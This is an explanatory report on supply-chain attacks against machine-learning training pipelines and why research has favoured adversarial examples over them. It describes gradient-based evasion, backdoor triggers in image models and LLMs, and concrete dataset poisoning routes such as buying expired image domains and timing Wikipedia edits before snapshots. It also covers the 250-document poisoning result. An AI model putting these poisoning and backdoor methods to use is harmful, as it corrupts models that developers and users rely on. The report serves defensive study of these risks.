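# Supply-chain attacks on machine-learning training pipelines, and why they get less attention than adversarial examples

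## What is a supply-chain attack on a training pipeline?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim gets from someone else. In ordinary software, this is usually a package of code. An attacker slips a change into a popular library, and every company that installs the next version installs the change too. Developers of machine-learning models also use outside code, along with text and images from strangers, data labels, other people's finished models and rented computers. An attacker who controls any of these can try to change the resulting model or break into the machines that produce it.

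The training pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a released model: data collection, software, computers, the training itself, evaluation, packaging and release. Authors disagree about where its supply chain ends. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) ends it when the model is ready to deploy, and includes the data, tools, services, software and hardware that developers need to build the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) extends it to the model's last use in production. Herpig's boundary suits a discussion of training better, though he notes that some systems keep learning from live data after deployment, so their training never fully ends.

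### One model, from web crawl to release

Developers who share a model often share only the finished parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For its Olmo 3 family of language models, the Allen Institute for AI also published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in enough detail to show what came from outside the institute.

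Data collection began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. The rest was mathematical web pages, research papers and Wikipedia. Strangers wrote nearly all of this text, and no team could read it all. Some of it had also been copied from one dataset to another. The research papers came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from RedPajama.

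Outsiders also made some of the tools used to process the data. The team used an existing program to extract text from web pages, an existing classifier to recognise English, and Google's Gemma 3 models to flag PDFs containing personal information. A filter determines what the model learns from, so anyone who can tamper with it has some influence over the model.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mixture. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The institute wrote its own training program, but the program runs on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and uses specialised routines from other groups for the heaviest calculations. Even the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's.

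The next stage was "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of that mixture is labeled "synthetic", and much of the synthetic text came from other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, an earlier Qwen model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. These models are suppliers to the pipeline, and each has a training pipeline and suppliers of its own.

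Fine-tuning adapts the general model to particular uses. The Olmo team trained the version that reasons step by step on worked answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that score well. The training material built on open datasets from other groups.

Throughout this process, the team tracked the base model on a set of 43 tasks, many of them public benchmarks, and chose between candidate data mixtures partly by their scores on these tasks. A benchmark can therefore influence training as well as measure the result. The team then released the models, datasets and code, so other people's pipelines could use Olmo as Olmo's own pipeline had used Qwen and Gemma.

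### Crafted inputs and poisoned data

Adversarial examples, the attack that made machine-learning security famous, require no access to any of these stages. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a finished model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence, though a person would still see a panda.

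The usual formula treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the general version, which for a bounded change to an image reads:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

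Goodfellow and colleagues also found a cheap way to get an approximate answer. Their fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

To force a particular wrong answer, an attacker can instead change the input in the direction that reduces the loss for that answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this variant.

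According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes matter because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the method shifts the output by εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the total shift is about 10.5, although each value contributes only about 0.00007 on average. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

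Throughout the calculation θ stays fixed. The attacker takes the model as it is and searches for an input that it handles badly.

Data poisoning works on θ. The attacker changes or adds training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Ordinary training, in the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, picks the parameters that minimise the total loss over a set of examples xᵢ with labels zᵢ:

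θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

A data poisoner inserts or edits some of the training examples, so the developer runs the correct algorithm on the wrong data and gets different parameters. Every copy of the model has the altered parameters, and the attacker may never need to touch a deployed system. But the attacker influences the parameters only indirectly, and the developer's filters and the rest of the training set may weaken the effect. An attacker who can edit the parameters themselves avoids this limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks that work through control of the model.

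Poisoning and supply-chain attacks overlap but are not the same. If a dishonest employee edits the company's own dataset, that is poisoning but not a supply-chain attack on the company, because nothing came from an outsider. Anyone who later downloads the resulting model and builds on it does suffer a supply-chain attack.

The panda picture shows an adversarial example, which is a different kind of attack. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reprinted the picture in its guidance on machine-learning supply chains and said that adversarial examples are not necessarily the result of a supply-chain attack. It added that knowing or subverting a model's supply chain can make them easier to produce. For instance, an attacker who knows which public model a company started from can craft inputs against that model and try them on the company's version, because adversarial examples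 made for one model often work on others.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a pattern of pixels, or a physical object in view of the camera. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that performed almost normally but read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a chosen sticker on them.

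Their formal definition shows why ordinary testing is a weak defence. In it, a customer pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches a target a*. A malicious trainer wants the model to reach a* on normal images and to give the attacker's chosen answer on every image that contains the trigger. If the test images contain no trigger, the accuracy score does not measure whether the model responds to one.

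Researchers have also fooled stop-sign classifiers with stickers and no backdoor. In that attack, which Gu and colleagues discuss, nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker must compute a sticker pattern that exploits its weaknesses. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker first, perhaps an ordinary yellow Post-it note, and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are designed to detect features and treat them specially.

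A backdoor attacker has extra freedom but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, needs influence both during training, to plant the behaviour, and after deployment, to present the trigger. An attacker using adversarial examples needs influence only after deployment.

### Dependencies, checkpoints and threat models

A dependency is a software package that another program needs in order to run. A transitive dependency is one that a program needs only because another of its dependencies needs it. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a working AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages, so a developer may never have heard of most of the code on a training machine.

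A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Developers save checkpoints during training to recover from a crash, measure progress or combine several versions; the final 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model is an average of three. Organisations also share models as checkpoints. Cesarano and Monperrus draw a distinction between training scripts and checkpoints that matters for security: a programmer can work out what a script will do by reading it, but nobody can work out what a model will do just by looking at the numbers in a checkpoint, because the behaviour sits in parameters that no one wrote by hand.

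A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning. For adversarial examples, the attacker's power can be described very briefly. Mądry and colleagues specify a set of allowed changes, such as every δ within the bound ε, and ask whether any of them fools the model. The BadNets threat model takes longer to describe. The attacker is a hired trainer who may alter the data, the training settings or the finished parameters, but must keep the network structure that the customer asked for and cannot see the customer's test images. A second version replaces the hired trainer with an online repository, from which the user downloads a model to retrain for a new task. Neither version covers a malicious software package, and a threat model for the whole pipeline has to cover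 many more suppliers.

### Altering a model and stealing from its makers

People use "supply-chain attack on AI" for two very different outcomes. In one, the attack changes the model's behavior, so that it misreads a sign, recommends unsafe code or performs worse in general. In the other, the attacker gets in through the pipeline and steals credentials, private data or the model's weights (its parameters), possibly without changing the model.

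Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack in early 2026 that stole secrets. The attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the build and release system of LiteLLM, a software library for applications that use language models, to publish a malicious version of the library. This version copied out cloud credentials, login keys and the secrets that server clusters store. Testing a model for strange behaviour would not have revealed the theft. If an attack instead poisons the training data, replacing stolen passwords does not repair the model.

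Theft can lead to alteration. Stolen credentials may give an attacker permission to edit a dataset or replace a checkpoint, but evidence of the theft alone doesn't show that the attacker did either. ODNI's list of possible consequences includes both the theft of training data and intellectual property and tampering with the algorithms that direct customers to products.

The word "backdoor" is also ambiguous. Software engineers use it for code that gives an intruder a hidden way into a computer, and Cesarano and Monperrus call the LiteLLM release "backdoored" in that sense. From here on, this report uses "backdoor" only for a behaviour of a model and calls harmful code in a package "malicious code".

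Writers also differ on what "adversarial" covers. Vassilev and colleagues apply "adversarial machine learning" to any attack that exploits the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, including poisoning and some thefts of private information as well as crafted inputs. Their taxonomy excludes conventional intrusions such as the LiteLLM theft, even though that was plainly a supply-chain attack. Other writers use "adversarial" much more narrowly. For example, the "adversarial attacks" in the title of Mądry and colleagues' paper are all altered inputs. The discussion below uses "adversarial machine learning" in NIST's broad sense. An "adversarial example" is a crafted input, and "evasion" is the use of such inputs against a deployed model.

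## Does research neglect the training pipeline, and why?

Gu and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper on a street-sign backdoor that security research on deep learning had mainly focused on adversarial examples. Adversarial examples still get more attention than any other kind of attack, but poisoning and backdoors now have a large literature too. The gap in attention is widest for the parts of the pipeline that look like ordinary software: dependencies, build and release systems, and the sites that distribute models.

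### What security researchers publish

A detailed count comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two of the authors reviewed each paper independently and noted the main kind of attack it considered. Adding up their entries gives this breakdown:

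| Main attack | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Model stealing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 23 | 24 | 41 | 88 |

Evasion accounts for just over half of the papers. Its share fell from 57% in 2019 to 49% in 2021, while poisoning's share rose from 17% to 27%. In 17 of the 18 poisoning papers, the attacker can write to the training data. In the other, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the attacker changes source code instead. The four categories have no obvious place for a malicious package or a hijacked build server.

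The count misses some relevant research. Apruzzese and colleagues left out 43 candidate papers, including those on federated learning, in which many parties train one model together without pooling their data. Researchers study poisoning there too, so the true share of poisoning is probably higher. The search also covered only attacks on machine learning, so it missed research on software packages in general, even though some of that research protects the machines used for training. At one of the four conferences in 2021, Duan and colleagues presented a study of package managers that uncovered 339 new malicious packages. It is not among the 88, although Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, call it the closest existing study of machine learning's software supply chain.

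The 88 papers run similar experiments. Seventy-eight consider only deep learning. Images are the test data in 63%, while only 5% test on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Nearly 80% attack a model on its own, without the software that would surround it in a product. Apruzzese and colleagues stress in their conference slides that only three papers estimate the cost of an attack in money. One gives the price of the projectors an attacker would need to fool an object detector with light, and the other two estimate that their queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. None of the 88 counts the attacker's working time.

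### What attackers have done

Researchers' focus on adversarial examples would be easy to explain if attackers used them heavily. Apruzzese and colleagues searched for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, but they found no evidence in the database of an incident caused by adversarial examples.

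They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these before they had 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

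In the 100 plausible cases, the phishers used crude tricks. They changed the styling of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the name in 16. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how attackers made any particular page. Their sample also contains only pages that received uncertain scores from the detector, so it would miss an adversarial example that got a confident "safe" score and never reached an analyst. Even so, the study shows that simple methods already cause trouble for a commercial detector, which gives attackers little reason to use methods that take more effort.

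*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, so this is not an independent finding. The paper does add that outsiders normally cannot see an intrusion detector's parameters or send it test queries, which is a reason to expect that attackers do not use gradients against these systems.

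### What practitioners worry about

Companies' worries have not matched the research either. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) asked 28 organisations in interviews which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. None chose "attacking the ML supply chain" or "exploit software dependencies".

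Those two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Each organisation could name only one attack, and four of them chose "backdoored ML", which was listed separately. Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper as their example of both backdoored models and supply-chain attacks, so some of those four may have been thinking of attacks through a supplier. The sample also leaned towards security-sensitive fields and included no startups.

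In the interviews, one security analyst said "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box" and thought that attacks on models sounded futuristic. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, three popular machine-learning frameworks, to be secure against manipulation already because large companies had released them. Customers of machine-learning cloud services expected the provider to handle security. People who trust their suppliers this much are unlikely to rank supply-chain attacks as their top concern.

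For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site, to find out why companies do so little about attacks on their models. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Some regarded machine learning and security as completely separate fields. Their machine-learning and security teams often had little contact, and it was unclear which team was responsible for defending the model. Freelancers may not be typical of staff at the largest AI developers, but a malicious dependency on a training machine is the sort of problem that each team could leave to the other.

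Gao and colleagues examined what developers write to each other while working, rather than what they choose to say in interviews. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (bug reports, feature requests and proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. One language model flagged any post that might concern a safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and a stronger one identified which safeguards it mentioned. Two security researchers checked a sample of 200 posts and found that the method caught 97.8% of the relevant ones, and that 78.9% of the posts it selected were relevant.

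Such posts made up 1.40% of the total for PyTorch, 1.83% for TensorFlow and 0.87% for Keras. The share tended to be higher for projects built on these frameworks, such as PyTorch Lightning (4.31%).

A low percentage does not prove that a project is careless. PyTorch's 1.40% is still 1,668 posts, and the highest score in the table, 13.98%, belongs to a beginners' course with only 279 posts. Developers' reasons for wanting safeguards are better evidence. The most widely discussed safeguard was version pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency. Gao and colleagues read the discussions and found that most developers wanted pinning to keep their programs working, not to guard against attackers. Few projects discussed measures aimed specifically at attacks. Only six had ten or more posts about isolating code, and none had that many about registering lookalike package names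 before an attacker could.

Maintainers sometimes resisted proposals to improve security. PyTorch's maintainers merged 64% of the security-related changes whose discussions had closed, against 75–90% in most of the projects. Two of the rejected changes would have made certain dependencies optional, explicitly to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. A maintainer doubted that removing one of these dependencies, a small package that many users needed anyway, was worth it. That is a reasonable judgment about one package, but a long series of such judgments leaves a project with many dependencies.

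Gao and colleagues ran the same analysis on 302,033 posts from 50 popular Linux projects unrelated to machine learning and found a similar distribution of percentages. Machine-learning developers therefore seem no less aware of supply-chain attacks than other programmers. Gao and colleagues argue that machine-learning developers ought to be more aware because they have more to protect. When the researchers counted, Hugging Face's Transformers library had 305 direct and transitive dependencies, while Requests, a widely used basic Python package, had 14.

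### Poisoning and backdoors have had plenty of study

Research has not neglected training as a whole. Poisoning was one of the field's main subjects, alongside evasion. Gu and colleagues recount that researchers first considered attacks on machine learning in spam filters, which keep learning from the mail they receive, and soon extended the work to intrusion detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes more than a decade of poisoning research, on everything from simple classifiers to language models. An earlier review, *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), found that most of the work it covered dealt with poisoning, gradient-based attacks, evasion and model stealing.

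Research on backdoors has grown especially fast. The review *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) collected 183 papers proposing defences against them. Nine leading security and AI conferences published 3 such papers in 2020, 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 51 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 36 in part of 2025. The four security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues searched account for 4 of the papers in 2021 and 14 in 2024. The full literature on backdoors is much larger, since this count covers only defences published at nine conferences.

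But nearly 60% of these defences start from a finished model and try to detect or remove a backdoor in it. Another 33% change how training works. Less than 5% either act before training begins or combine several stages. So even researchers who study an attack on training mostly work on the finished model. Abad and colleagues think this neglects the stages where a defence would be more effective.

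*Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) already listed attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, such as tampering with the models in a public collection. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, argued that openly shared models have a supply-chain problem and that attackers have already exploited some of the risks. Coverage is still patchy. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), existing protections concentrate on signing software and locking dependency versions, and rarely extend to the prompt templates and configuration files that developers share along with a model.

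### The move to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Since about 2022, much of the attention that once went to altered images has gone to attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it.

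Research on older subjects has levelled off at the same time. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, found that the number of papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then stabilised. It links this to growing interest in threats to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) cites jailbreak papers from USENIX Security and NeurIPS in 2024, IEEE S&P in 2025 and ICLR in 2026, all leading security or AI conferences. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a review of prompt injection, cites at least three papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection from IEEE S&P in 2026 alone. Two of those are also reviews, which researchers don't usually write until a subject has a good deal of literature to organise. Reference lists like these show where interest has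 gone, but not what share of all security research it makes up.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target chatbots rather than image classifiers, but like earlier adversarial examples, they are crafted inputs to a model that has already been trained.

### Why the software gets less study

Adversarial examples are easy to study and score. A researcher can download a model and some test images, alter the images within a fixed bound, and report how many the model gets wrong. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes this as the standard way to judge a model's robustness, and says it is unclear how the underlying threat model applies to real deployments. Backdoors are nearly as easy to study. The researcher poisons a small dataset, trains a model and measures how often the attack succeeds. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of backdoor defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10,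 two collections of tiny images that models can train on quickly.

This explanation fits the publication counts well. The attacks with the most papers are those that researchers can measure on a standard benchmark. A compromised build server has no comparable benchmark score, and a researcher who wants to study one has to set up a whole software project first.

Scores that are easy to measure can also mislead. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608, so the winning attack looks almost twice as efficient. But the winners were a team of two who submitted their last entry on day 42, after watching how their rivals did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, so a real attacker might well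 prefer that method.

Academic rewards probably matter too, though the evidence is less direct. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was greater in security conferences and journals (189 attack papers to 90 defence papers) than in AI venues (332 to 297). Zhang argues that an attack need only break one system once, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks, including new ones designed to beat it. Each newly released model also provides a new target for another attack paper.

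Zhang's figures describe the balance between attack and defence, but do little to explain why researchers prefer one kind of attack to another. An attack on a training pipeline could be as novel as a jailbreak, and the growth of backdoor research shows that reviewers have no general objection to attacks on training. The preference for novelty may discourage research on malicious packages in particular, since the basic technique is old, and may discourage routine defensive work even more, such as checking who can publish a new version of a library.

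Outsiders also have trouble getting access to real systems. Only about a fifth of the 88 papers Apruzzese and colleagues counted experimented on a model in practical use, and none attacked a system whose workings are hidden from the people it affects. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers. Before any classifier judges a post's content, other layers check whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine and whether its behaviour looks normal. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it. Researchers who have never seen such a system cannot easily build a realistic copy.

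Limited access explains less of this neglect than it seems to, however, because much of the supply chain is public. Researchers can't inspect a company's private build servers, but anyone can read PyTorch's code, its dependency list and the arguments among its developers, as Gao and colleagues did. Olmo 3's data and code are also open. Researchers have better access to open dependencies like these than to Facebook's spam filter.

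The remaining explanation is that machine-learning researchers see attacks on packages and servers as ordinary software security, which they can leave to others. This explanation has the most direct evidence, because researchers have written that view into the scope of their work. Mink and colleagues excluded threats "not unique to ML" from their interviews because, they reasoned, traditional security measures can deal with them. The NIST taxonomy makes much the same distinction.

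This division of labour is sensible. A stolen password is much the same problem on a server that trains models as on any other, and specialists in malicious packages know far more about them than most machine-learning researchers do. But it works less well when detecting an attack requires both kinds of expertise. Gao and colleagues say that treating machine-learning frameworks like any other software has produced a "false sense of security", because an attacker who controls a dependency can weaken a model without doing anything that ordinary security tools look for. A specialist in malicious packages might not recognise the harmful change, and a specialist in adversarial examples would probably not be reading the package. In the companies that Mink and colleagues heard about, the two groups often did not talk to each other.

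Finally, victims may not notice attacks or may keep quiet about them. Mink and colleagues suspect that more attacks on models occur than are recorded, since they are hard to detect and model auditing is recent. Defences also go unrecorded because, as Zhang notes, companies have little reason to publish them.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined about 2.2 million developer discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability", but a trained classifier labelled 14%, or 312,868, as security-related. The number of security-related discussions has grown far faster than the number of formal vulnerability reports. Dependency problems and unsafe ways of loading saved files were among the most common subjects. The 14% is compatible with the much lower percentages in Gao and colleagues' study, which counted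 only mentions of particular safeguards. It includes accidental problems as well as malicious ones, so it doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the classifier on only 100 labelled posts.

Under-reporting could help explain why companies spend so little on defence, but not why researchers chose adversarial examples, because recorded attacks with those are rare too. Of the three real attacks that Mink and colleagues cite, two involved poisoning. Attackers corrupted the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Researchers guided by incident reports would have had at least as much reason to begin with training data. They seem to have chosen what to study based on which experiments they could run and what their own field covered.

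### Why study adversarial examples at all?

Adversarial examples also help researchers find out what a model has learned, which weakens the objection that real attackers are scarce. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linearity, for instance, would matter even if nobody attacked a model. Apruzzese and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that adversarial examples have uses outside security, such as making models more reliable.

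There is also a case for preparing early. Security engineers generally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on one can fail suddenly. If a model's parameters are published, as Olmo 3's are, the attacker needs no leak, because anyone can download the model and compute its gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test against attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that a company with a limited budget should deal with the likely attacks first. They quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detectors.

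An attacker without access to gradients may not need them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by arguing that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever helps most and repeat. Gradients make the search more efficient, but both methods exploit the same weakness. The phishers who blurred logos and cropped images were arguably doing a slow version of this search by hand.

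Knowledge of adversarial examples also helps protect the training pipeline. Gao and colleagues demonstrated tampered dependencies that work partly by making a model easier to fool or by disabling its protection against crafted inputs. A reviewer has to know what those protections do to recognize such a change as harmful.

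## How can poisoned data change a model?

An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's computers. But for the attack to work, enough poisoned data has to get into the dataset, and its effect has to last through the rest of training.

### How a few examples teach a conditional behaviour

Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to let through any email that contains a certain made-up word. The attacker takes some ordinary spam, adds the word, and gets these emails into the filter's training set labeled "not spam". The rest of the training set is genuine.

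Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the developer's task as a single sum over clean and poisoned examples. Splitting that sum in two makes the attack easier to follow:

θ* = argmin over θ of [ Σ L(F_θ(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(F_θ(x′), y′) over poisoned examples ]

Here x′ is an input with the trigger added and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. A model can keep both sums small by answering normally when the trigger is absent and giving y′ when it is present, so ordinary training finds parameters that do roughly that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the result a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

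A very simple filter shows why a handful of examples can be enough. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and converts the total into a probability of spam. After each training email, it changes the weight of every word in that email by −η·e, where η is the learning rate and e is the error (the predicted probability minus the correct label, with spam as 1). Words that are not in the email keep their weights. No clean email contains the made-up word, so after n poisoned emails its weight has changed by:

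Δw = −η · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of clean emails, so adding more of them wouldn't weaken the attack. Suppose η is 0.1 and the filter would otherwise rate each poisoned email 99% likely to be spam. If only the made-up word's weight moved, fifty poisoned emails would lower that rating to just under 60%, and a hundred would lower it to about 20%. The filter's accuracy on normal mail wouldn't change, because a word's weight affects only emails that contain the word.

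Neural networks are messier because they have no parameter reserved for the trigger. Later training on clean data can therefore disturb the learned response to the trigger, and the poisoned data can affect the model's other behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine how far the simple picture applies to these networks.

### Getting poison into a web dataset

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

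Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. People who use the dataset download the images themselves, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. In the meantime some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60 a year, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

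COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day it was released because 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost under $1,000 to buy. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the list, which gave the earliest domains time to expire. To see whether people still downloaded older lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

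Researchers tested whether controlling a tiny share of a dataset was enough to change a model. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. An attacker who buys a domain can replace the images hosted there but can't edit their captions in the dataset, so the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The attack was meant to make the model mislabel one particular picture, and it succeeded 60% of the time. A similar attack got a chosen picture wrongly flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

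The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the program that takes them copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before the program reaches it. The snapshot will keep the bad version permanently, even after volunteers fix the live page.

Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user check whether a file has changed since the maintainer saw it. Hashes can't detect text that was already malicious when the crawler first collected it. Common Crawl, which supplied most of Olmo 3's text, stores the pages themselves, so an attacker would have to publish the poison before the crawl and then get it through the developer's filters. Filtering and deduplication removed about 96% of the documents collected for Olmo 3.

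### 250 documents

Researchers had usually described an attacker's power as the share of the training data the attacker could poison. That makes large models look safer, because 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

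The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that an influential earlier study found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

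The backdoor had a modest aim, which was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began as normal text, then contained the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

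The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents had much the same effect on the 13-billion-parameter model as on the smallest model, even though the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

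The spam filter would lead one to expect this, but Souly and colleagues suggest instead that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets any dilution. Their main experiment can't separate the two explanations, since model size and the amount of clean text mostly grew together. The versions with half and double the usual text help somewhat, because the amount of clean text changed fourfold while model size stayed fixed, and the attack still worked.

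A second set of experiments used Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published its intermediate checkpoints. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples processed before each update) made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

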